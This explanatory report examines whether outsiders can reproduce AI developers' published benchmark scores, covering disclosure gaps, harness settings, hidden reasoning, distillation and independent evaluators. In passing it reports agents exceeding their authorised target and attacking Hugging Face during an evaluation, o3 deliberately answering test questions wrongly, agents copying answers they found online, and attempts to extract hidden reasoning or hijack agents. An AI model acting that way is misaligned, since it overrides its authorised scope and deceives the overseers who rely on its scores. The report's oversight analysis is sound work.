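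Part of the gap may come from how the results were collected, so the 0.0% doesn't mean that developers never publish their settings. A developer may state its output limit in a footnote or appendix that nobody has copied into the database, and Anthropic has published such limits for at least one model, as described below. Independent testers' results probably also reach the database more often as harness exports, which include the settings automatically.

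*Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from EvalEval, the coalition behind the cards, takes a stricter view and treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer deliberately chose not to make. This is unfair to a developer that disclosed the detail somewhere else. Still, an outsider comparing hundreds of results may never find an output limit on page 170 of a PDF, so the audit reasonably measures how much information is easy to find.

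### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports with STREAM, which they had helped write. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

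STREAM's checklist has 28 questions, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders. At most 23 apply to any one test. At least one report met 16 of the criteria in part or in full for at least one test, and eight of those in full. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
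| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could improve their disclosures by copying each other. All three reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory protocols. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

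None of the reports met the other seven criteria. One requires full details of elicitation, including the prompts, scaffold, sampling and compute, and is probably the most important for a re-run. Another requires an example question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just recall of facts.

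The virology test also shows how much the answer format can affect scores. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI disclosed that it had asked the models to pick the single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An outsider who followed SecureBio's recommendation would therefore have given o3 a score 15 points lower than OpenAI's, though part of the difference may come from the questions, since OpenAI had used an early version of the set.

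Reed and colleagues warn that three reports may not represent the industry, but their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Model reports in 2026

Some 2026 reports are clear about which model the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that all results come from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. The two models have the same weights but different safeguards, and each section names the one Anthropic tested. A few sentences like these meet most of STREAM's criteria on model versions. An appendix also gives the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably the websites the model couldn't visit during the test. An outsider needs this list to re-run the test.

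Anthropic says that it generally takes rival models' scores from the other developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Two scores in the same row of a table may therefore come from different harnesses. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that developers across the industry may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same test.

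Developers now often state which version of a test they used. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine tests from OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2, which came out in November 2026. Eight of the names include a version number, though one of those eight is an internal OpenAI test, so outsiders can't use the number to find the questions. Version numbers help readers avoid bad comparisons. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. The 17-point difference could come from the models, the test versions or both.

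Press coverage can get even a model's name wrong. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* compares Gemini 4 Carbon with a "Gemini 4 Astra" on a test of long documents. There is no Gemini 4 Astra, and the newspaper probably meant Gemini 4 Argon. If developers put the API identifier next to every score, readers could catch such mistakes more easily.

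Developers also make mistakes in their own reports. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and corrected it on 3 June, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. An outsider who started a re-run between those dates would have used the wrong budget. A settings file exported from the harness would probably have prevented this mistake. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, replacing a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores on the public puzzles with one for the semi-private set. Both reports list these changes at the front, which is good practice.

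### What an outsider could repeat

The table lists some of the details available for five sets of results from 2026, and an obstacle that an outsider would face.

| Result | Published details include | Obstacle to a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Harness, effort, token budgets, memory, time limits and number of attempts | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models |
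| Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Harness and share of attempts that the safeguards interrupted | The safeguards may change |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Edition of the test and model identifier | Safeguards send many cybersecurity tasks to an older model |
| GLM-5.3 on its developer's tests | Name and exact release of the scaffold | The scaffold is another company's product |
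| GPT-6 Astra on a test of staying within its assignment | Safeguard setting for the model it was compared with | OpenAI built the test itself |

The best-documented of these scores is Claude Mythos Preview's on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks five times, and the model averaged 82%. The model used maximum reasoning effort, with a total budget of 1 million tokens per task and up to 32,000 output tokens per request. Anthropic ran the tests in Harbor, an open framework for testing agents, using its Terminus-2 agent and the default parser. The system guaranteed each task the recommended memory and stopped it if it used more than three times that amount. Anthropic kept the benchmark's own time limits.

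With the same release of Harbor, an outsider could rebuild nearly all of this. They could also estimate a rough margin of error from the number of attempts. If they also ran five attempts per task, chance alone should rarely make the two averages differ by more than 5 points, and the margin would be smaller if the model is consistent on most tasks.

However, most outsiders can't get Mythos Preview. Anthropic offers the later Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 directly only to organisations it has vetted. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an independent leaderboard that also used Terminus 2, ranked GPT-5.5 first in June 2026, with 73.2%. Mythos Preview's 82% would have put it at the top, so Vals AI had probably not tested it. An outsider could run the same set-up with a public Claude model, but that would test a different model.

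Safeguards are a smaller obstacle if the developer reports their effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Its safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts, which then fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0%. If the fallbacks account for the whole 3.7-point gap, they lowered the success rate on the affected attempts by about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209). An outsider who saw fallbacks on 30% of attempts could then expect a score of around 83%.

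For Opus 5.5, too, many cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026). The article also describes a protection that stops API users from rewriting Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning. This protection applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. A harness that edits old messages to save space might therefore work on an older account but fail on a new one, even with the same model identifier.

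GLM-5.3 avoids most of these problems because anyone can download its weights. According to Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, GLM-5.3's developer ran every evaluation inside Claude Code 2.1.207. Outsiders need this kind of detail, but they depend on Anthropic, a competitor of the developer, to keep that release available.

The worst-documented result in the table is GPT-6 Astra's score on a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In the launch announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. It is unclear from that sentence whether Astra was also tested without those safeguards.

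The 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If Astra stayed in scope in 20 out of 20 attempts, its true rate of going too far could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With 1,000 attempts, that upper limit would be 0.3%. An outsider can request Astra through the API and write similar tasks, but re-running the original test requires OpenAI's tasks, its rule for deciding when a model has gone too far, and the safeguard setting.

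### When someone else runs the same test

Three parties have reported scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is rare. OpenAI reported 83.4% with its own Codex software, according to a comparison table in R&D World (2026). Anthropic ran GPT-5.5 with a small open harness, mini-SWE-agent, and got about 83%. Harbor's leaderboard listed about 81%. If each party made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, chance alone could explain gaps of this size. A rival and an independent leaderboard therefore roughly confirmed OpenAI's score.

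That conclusion depends on which of OpenAI's figures is right. In its article on agentic coding, R&D World gives OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 as 88.0%, which would be 5 points above Anthropic's result and 7 above Harbor's. The 88.0% is probably a mix-up, because the magazine's table gives it as the score of Mythos 5, but OpenAI could have rerun GPT-5.5 with a different set-up. A dated record of each score, with its harness and settings, would show which explanation is right.

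The source of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores is less clear. Anthropic reported 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. The 57.9% is probably OpenAI's own result, since OpenAI's table, as reproduced on the blog of the software company Vellum, gives almost the same figure, 57.7%. If so, each developer scored its own model, and neither has checked the other's score.

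The scores contain a clue about the number of attempts. The test has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, a company that also publishes a leaderboard for it. With one attempt per task, a model can score 65.2% (43 tasks) or 66.7% (44 tasks) but nothing in between. If every task got the same number of attempts, the smallest number that gives 66.4% is five, with 219 successes out of 330. The same is true of 57.9%, with 191 successes. (Vellum's 57.7% would take at least nine attempts per task, so it may be a typing error.)

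With five attempts per task, chance should rarely produce a gap of more than about 7.4 points between these two models. The actual gap is 8.5 points, so it probably reflects a real difference, though the harness, the effort setting or the model could be the cause. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives that smaller, cheaper model a score of 70.6%, 4.2 points above Opus 5.5, but chance could explain this gap. Anthropic has said that small differences in scores no longer reliably reflect how frontier models perform in practice.

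Vals AI, an independent tester, has compared Opus 5.5 and Astra with the same harness, Terminus 2, but on an older edition of the benchmark. Its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports scores of 87.64% for Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for Astra. These figures match 234 and 233 successes in three attempts at each of the 89 tasks, which would put Opus 5.5 ahead by a single attempt. The larger gap on version 4.0 could still be real, since that version is harder and leaves more room for models to differ. But the near tie on the older edition makes it more valuable to run both models on version 4.0 with the same harness.

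Outside testing before release doesn't necessarily check the developer's scores. METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR was testing whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, not whether Anthropic's published scores were right. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

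The most detailed public records of Terminal-Bench runs are on the test's own platforms. The creators' results for Terminal-Bench 3.0 include a chart with one point for each attempt, marked as a pass, a failure or an error. It has 370 attempts for GPT-5.6 Terra, which is five for each of the 74 tasks, but only 265 for Fable 5. A reader who saw only the percentages wouldn't know that 105 attempts were unaccounted for.

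Harbor also has public job records that anyone can download with one command. One record shows that Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code 2.1.123, scored 0.60 on a statistical sampling task. It also lists the tokens used, the cost of $4.60 and the type of error, a timeout. Developers that already use Harbor could probably publish similar records for their own runs with little extra work.

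## Which elements do developers withhold, and why?

When a model report omits a detail, the developer may have forgotten it, not known it or decided to keep it secret, and readers usually can't tell which. Reed and colleagues found seven STREAM criteria that none of the three model reports they examined met, and could only suggest that the developers hadn't thought of them or had run into a practical obstacle. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have publicly explained why they hide their models' raw reasoning, but Reed and colleagues had to guess why developers withhold scaffolds and sample questions.

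### Settings, run counts and snapshot names

Sampling settings, budgets and run counts take a few lines to disclose. The answers in a test about biological weapons may be hazardous, but these details don't help anyone make a weapon. While drafting STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues consulted people familiar with this kind of testing at major AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. The published criteria still include the temperature, the resource limits and the number of runs, so the reviewers apparently had no convincing objection to those.

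Lack of time before a launch is a more plausible reason, but it explains only a short delay, and many of the disclosures would be quick to write. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Reed and colleagues add that developers could fill some gaps by copying details from the paper that introduced the test. A developer could also add missing settings after publication, just as Anthropic corrected its report on Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it.

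The number of runs is more awkward to disclose than the temperature. If a developer disclosed that it ran a test five times and reported the best result, readers would ask about the other four scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found that companies tested several variants of a model and overfitted to particular benchmarks. They also warn that experimenters have an incentive to report the conditions that favor their hypothesis. A developer that withholds the run count to avoid such questions is unlikely to say so, and outsiders can only infer the reason. But disclosing the count wouldn't help attackers and would help competitors very little, so readers can reasonably be suspicious when it's missing.

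Legal caution could also lead developers to withhold details. Any extra detail may turn out to be wrong, and California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers might prefer a short report. However, a settings file exported from the harness is unlikely to contain mistakes, and a score can also mislead readers if the developer leaves out the conditions under which it was obtained.

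For a released model, the developer has nothing to protect by leaving out the snapshot name, because customers already use it.

Some information is missing because the developer doesn't have it. A developer that tests a competitor's model through an API can't see which hardware produced the answers. It also can't promise outsiders an exact repetition if the provider doesn't offer one. A model report could mark such fields "unknown" or "unavailable" and use "withheld" only for deliberate omissions. It could then give a reason for each omission, as SB 53 already requires for redactions.

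### Grader prompts

A grader prompt often includes a reference answer, so publishing it could reveal the test's answers or, in biology, a dangerous protocol. McCaslin and colleagues therefore accept a redacted prompt. In their example, the grader compares each step of a laboratory protocol written by the model with the most similar step in a reference answer, and awards a point if the two match in content and level of detail. The published version has placeholders for the question, the response and the reference answer, so outsiders can reuse the grading instructions without seeing the biological content.

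A developer might also worry that competitors would train their models to score well with a published grader. Good grading has commercial value. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model (one whose grades steer another model's training) by having it grade answers against rubrics. But DeepSeek was using Claude's judgment on a large scale, and a page of grading instructions doesn't provide that. If the developer still wants to protect its rubric, it can publish the general instructions, the grading model's identifier and how often that model agreed with human experts.

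### Scaffolds and test environments

Reed and colleagues suggest two reasons developers don't fully describe how they prompted and equipped their models. The details might help attackers or be commercially valuable.

Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason to withhold a scaffold, but outsiders most need to know about a scaffold when it adds, say, 20 points to a score. The developer can keep it private and run the test again with an open scaffold. If the model scores 80% with the private scaffold and 71% with the open one, outsiders can check the 71%. They would have to take the other nine points on trust, but they would know how much of the score depended on the private scaffold. When the scaffold is a product that customers can install, such as Claude Code, the developer can disclose its name, release number and any changed settings without revealing secrets.

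Developers describe their scaffolds when doing so helps them, as OpenAI did with the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize later published GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without such settings. Readers learned more from both scores than they would have from either alone, and OpenAI's model also looked better.

Disclosing methods of getting around safeguards does risk helping attackers. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public step-by-step instructions. Developers can still report how much effort they put into jailbreaking the model. An invented example in STREAM gives the number of jailbreaking techniques (47) and the time the red team spent developing them (six weeks) without describing the techniques. The risk of helping attackers is not a reason to withhold a scaffold that lets a model run Python on mathematics questions.

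A developer could also argue that describing its test environment would make that environment less secure. The concern is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Network addresses, passwords and known weaknesses could help an intruder get in or an agent get out. But outsiders can re-run the evaluation on their own isolated machines without those details. They need the tools, the software versions, and the memory and time limits.

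### Test questions

Some test questions are dangerous to publish, and their answers are even more dangerous. ISED cites, for example, datasets that explain in detail how to make weapons or conduct cyberattacks. It advises evaluators to describe how they created and validated such a dataset, and possibly to include some synthetic examples.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for a real test question, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Their example calls for a four-part protocol for modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the trait to enhance blacked out. The sample answer shows little more than the length of the missing passages, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. OpenAI published similar redacted material in a 2024 study of AI-aided biological threats, so developers can do this.

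Redacted questions help readers judge what a test measures, but nobody can re-run the test from them. For the most dangerous tests, the risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the full questions, even though this prevents the public from repeating the evaluation. That risk doesn't justify withholding the number of questions, the settings or the grades, and it doesn't apply to a mathematics test in the same model report.

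When developers keep harmless questions private, it is usually to prevent contamination. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. This raises scores more on hard tests. Suppose a model memorises the answers to 50 of 500 questions. If it would have answered 80% of those 50 correctly anyway, it gains 10 correct answers, or 2 percentage points. If it would have answered only 20% correctly, it gains 40, or 8 points.

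Publishing one sample question does far less damage. On a 500-question test, it can change a later model's score by at most 0.2 points. On Anthropic's 33-question test about biological weapons, it could change the score by 3 points, but the developer could exclude the published question from later scores. Reed and colleagues also conclude that a single example gives readers most of the benefit at little risk.

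ISED proposes publishing some of the questions and withholding the rest as a control. Suppose a developer randomly splits a test into two halves of 250 questions and publishes one. A later model scores 86% on the published half and 78% on the private half. Because the halves contain different questions, the binomial formula applies and gives a 95% margin of about 6.7 points for the difference. The 8-point gap therefore suggests contamination. Equal scores would be less informative, because a developer could train the model on questions generated from the published ones, which might raise both scores. For this reason, ISED says that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially, though they still disagree about how much.

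Publishing a test can also spoil it even if no model is trained on it. Web-browsing agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, found a test's answers on Hugging Face and copied them. Evaluators can block websites that host the answers, as Anthropic does for Humanity's Last Exam, but they have to find all of them.

Once a developer retires a test, contamination is no longer a reason to keep it secret. The developer could then publish the questions, but outsiders would still need the model to re-run the test. If the questions came out after two years, a model snapshot as short-lived as GPT-5's would no longer be available, though outsiders with the logs could still re-grade its answers.

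Developers may also lack the right to publish the questions. Several tests in the reports that Reed and colleagues examined came from other organisations. For example, Anthropic's 33 questions came from Deloitte, and SecureBio created the virology test. A contract could forbid publication, but this is a guess because the terms aren't public. The developer can at least name the owner, so that outsiders know whom to ask for access. A licence for the questions also probably wouldn't stop the developer from publishing its own settings.

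### Unreleased checkpoints and models without safeguards

The risk of misuse is an even stronger reason to withhold a model without safeguards than to withhold a test question. A dangerous question reveals at most one piece of information, but a model without safeguards can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the user's equipment, so few people would want a developer to publish one just to let others check a score.

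However, a developer can withhold a model and still disclose the test. It can report results for the versions with and without safeguards, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. If it also runs both versions on a harmless public test, outsiders can repeat that test on the released model.

Many unreleased checkpoints are unfinished versions that few customers would want. Developers withhold them because keeping one available takes computing capacity and its name could reveal an unannounced product. Neither reason justifies hiding that the developer tested a checkpoint. The developer can call it "checkpoint A, three weeks before release" and run the final version on the same questions.

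### Why developers hide the model's reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 and showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists three considerations behind this decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model expresses its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it couldn't train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users. The raw text might then contain things that OpenAI didn't want users to see, perhaps out of concern for them, its own reputation or both.

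OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's reasoning had disadvantages. Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was unhappy with the decision as someone who builds software on language models. He took OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that the company didn't want others to train their models on o1's reasoning.

The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train a model to make its reasoning presentable, but a weaker reason to keep that reasoning out of test logs, because a model doesn't change when researchers read its old answers. OpenAI included o1-preview's reasoning on several hard problems in its announcement, so it evidently didn't object to publishing a selection.

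As of June 2026, OpenAI still didn't provide raw reasoning through its API. Users could request summaries, although they might have to verify their organisation first for the latest models. An older OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, says that users see only summaries "for safety". But people who run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read all of the reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that its hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". OpenAI doesn't seem to think that raw reasoning is always too dangerous to show. Competitive advantage probably explains more of the difference than safety does, since OpenAI's flagship models are more worth copying than gpt-oss.

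Google has given different reasons at different times. When it replaced raw reasoning with summaries, product manager Logan Kilpatrick said the change made the Gemini app cleaner and that very few users read the reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Those reasons make sense for a consumer app but not for a test log, which people open for the details. In the Google forum thread *Massive Regression*, a staff member acknowledged that developers had a good use for raw reasoning and predicted that access to it could become "a critical requirement" as models do more while they reason, such as using tools. If a model runs commands during hidden reasoning, a log that omits the reasoning may also omit some of the model's actions.

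In February 2026, Google reported that attackers had tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. They used more than 100,000 prompts, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and Google said it had protected the reasoning. Google (2026) described such attempts to copy a model as a form of corporate espionage.

Anthropic's API never returns raw reasoning either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model summarises it, which Anthropic says prevents misuse. Many recent Claude models omit even the summary by default, so an outsider who doesn't request it gets a log with no readable reasoning. Several of these models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

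### Does the risk of copying justify withholding logs?

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it without permission. The stronger model's reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows each step that led to the final answer, and perhaps how the model detected a mistake.

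Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of this. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

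These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. It said it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, which outsiders can't inspect. Still, three American developers have reported similar attempts, and the commercial motive is obvious.

The risk of copying is a weak reason to withhold the reasoning from one test, but a much better reason to withhold it from all of them. One run of the 500-question test produces 500 pieces of reasoning, about 0.3% of the more than 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But a model report might cover 40 such tests with five attempts per question. That makes 100,000 pieces, about the number of prompts in the campaign against Gemini. The logs would also include grades, so a competitor could pick out the correct solutions.

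It's also a weak reason to withhold the rest of the log if the model is public, because competitors can already buy final answers and tool calls through the API. They can learn from those outputs too, and most of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges seem to have been about coding and tool use. But publishing the log of a restricted model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, would give them something new.

Outsiders can check most of the grading without seeing the model's reasoning. They need only the final answers for the 500-question test, and the finished code and the tests for a coding agent. But they can miss evidence of intent, such as the reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 decided to deliberately answer test questions wrongly. Anthropic says its summaries of the reasoning preserve the key ideas, but a reader who can't see the original can't verify that for a particular answer.

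### Encrypted reasoning

A model can use its earlier reasoning even if the user can't read it. OpenAI and Anthropic can return the reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with the next request. This is enough for a re-run, because the model produces new reasoning during the re-run and can use it in later turns.

On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's protection against rewriting Claude's earlier context now covers old API accounts as well as new ones, according to *Preserved thinking*. The API returns an error if a user edits the messages, tools or instructions that came before a piece of reasoning, because such edits could get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning.

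If a harness shortens old messages, its users can avoid the error by letting the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens. They can instead use Anthropic's own method of summarizing conversations. A developer should say which method it used and whether the API dropped any reasoning, because either could change the score.

Anthropic also restricts the reuse of reasoning from shared logs. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can have Claude read it. Suppose Anthropic published a log of a 100-turn task and an outsider wanted to continue from turn 50 to see whether Claude would repeat a mistake. The API would accept the request but drop the reasoning from the first 49 turns, so Claude would continue from its earlier actions without the reasons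 for them. The outsider could still restart the task from the first turn.

Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for this restriction. Reasoning can contain private information, and people who share a transcript can't check for it because the text is encrypted. This precaution is sensible for customers' conversations but matters less for most tests, since the developer chose the questions and can read the reasoning before publishing anything. Tests based on real users' requests are an exception, and so are logs that name human graders. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out details that would identify a grader.

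### Releasing part of a log, or releasing it later

Logs can embarrass developers because they may show a model refunding a customer twice the correct amount or copying an answer from the internet, and journalists could quote the worst of thousands of attempts. This probably makes some companies reluctant to publish logs, though that is again an inference. McCaslin and colleagues note that Merck concealed worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. These cases show why the public shouldn't rely on a company's own account of its safety tests, though they don't show that AI developers are hiding anything comparable.

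Detailed records published by evaluators have often led to corrections, as with the empty answers in Stanford's HELM records and the cheating on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The HELM correction helped the model's reputation.

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing a whole log and publishing nothing, because the risks differ from one part to another.

| Part of the log | Main risk | What the developer could release |
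|---|---|---|
| Settings, run identifiers and errors | None for a released model | Everything, at launch |
| Grade and token count for each question | Very small | Everything, at launch, with question identifiers |
| Harmless questions and answers from a private test | Contamination | One example at launch and the rest when it retires the test |
| Dangerous questions and answers | Misuse | A redacted example |
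| Commands and their results | Exposed passwords, or solutions to private tasks | The transcript without those passages |
| Reasoning | Copying | Summaries, plus the raw text for a random sample |

A fairly small sample of raw reasoning can reveal a common problem. If a model cheated on 25 of the 500 questions, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of those 25 about 93% of the time. The reasoning from 50 questions would be of little use to a competitor. The developer shouldn't pick the sample itself, because it could leave out the cheating. An outsider could choose the question numbers once the developer can no longer change the log.

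A developer that withholds a log can still publish the file's hash at launch. If it releases the log a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the file. Alternatively, it can publish an encrypted copy at launch and the key later. Outsiders then have the file and don't depend on the developer to keep it. But the developer can't take the encrypted file back, and a leaked key would expose everything in it. That risk is acceptable for a mathematics test, but for answers about biological weapons it is safer to publish only the hash.

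## Can a re-run be arranged when the evidence cannot be published?

A developer that can't publish its questions, logs or model can still show them to a chosen outsider, who checks the score and publishes the result. Readers then have to trust the outsider. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of that trust, but they are much harder to use on the largest models.

### A statement from someone who has seen the evidence

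McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the model report, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. They call this an attestation. If the 500 questions were about pathogens, for example, the developer could send an institute the questions, the grader's prompt and the log.

The value of an attestation depends on what the institute did with this material, so the statement should specify whether the institute only read the questions, re-graded the stored answers or re-ran the test. In the first two cases, readers also have to trust that the developer handed over the real log and didn't leave out other runs.

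METR has done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and METR's review (2026) covers the redactions in the public version. A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was less complete. It explains that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

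### Testing by government institutes and other outsiders

An institute with early access can test versions of a model that the public never gets, as UK AISI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both institutes. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

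CAISI's work made the product safer, but it didn't check any score OpenAI had published. OpenAI describes its work with independent labs as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, since a new method can find problems the developer missed. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists confirming developers' evaluations as a purpose of third-party assessment. Repeating a test can be cheap. With 12,000 output tokens per question, one run of the 500-question test would cost about $150 at the price of Claude Opus 5. An institute could pick one or two of the developer's tests and repeat them during its early access.

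The AI Evaluator Forum, a membership group for evaluators, has a standard for such work called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped develop it, explains how it applies the standard:

- It asks for snapshots close to the deployed configuration, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses what it got and says publicly if that wasn't enough.
- It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding it receives.
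- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- It publishes the harness, scaffold, tools and settings it used, unless they are sensitive.
- Developers can point out confidential business information before publication but can't remove unfavorable results. SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

An evaluator that follows these rules publishes much of what a re-run requires, which is more than most developers do for their own tests.

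### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to another organisation. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at his company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

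Six METR employees have since moved into Anthropic's offices, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported in October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
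|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk evaluators | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Excluded | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
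| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| If the evaluator disagrees | METR can say publicly that the redactions went too far | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

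None of the four organisations at OpenAI is assigned to reproduce published scores. Transluce comes closest, because it will have access to OpenAI's alignment tests and their results and will examine the tests' quality and coverage. But it has only six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models. METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

An embedded evaluator could find out how many times the developer ran a test, which even a full log of one run doesn't show. That requires broad access, because an evaluator who gets only selected files may never learn that others exist. METR and Redwood Research ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing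 gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

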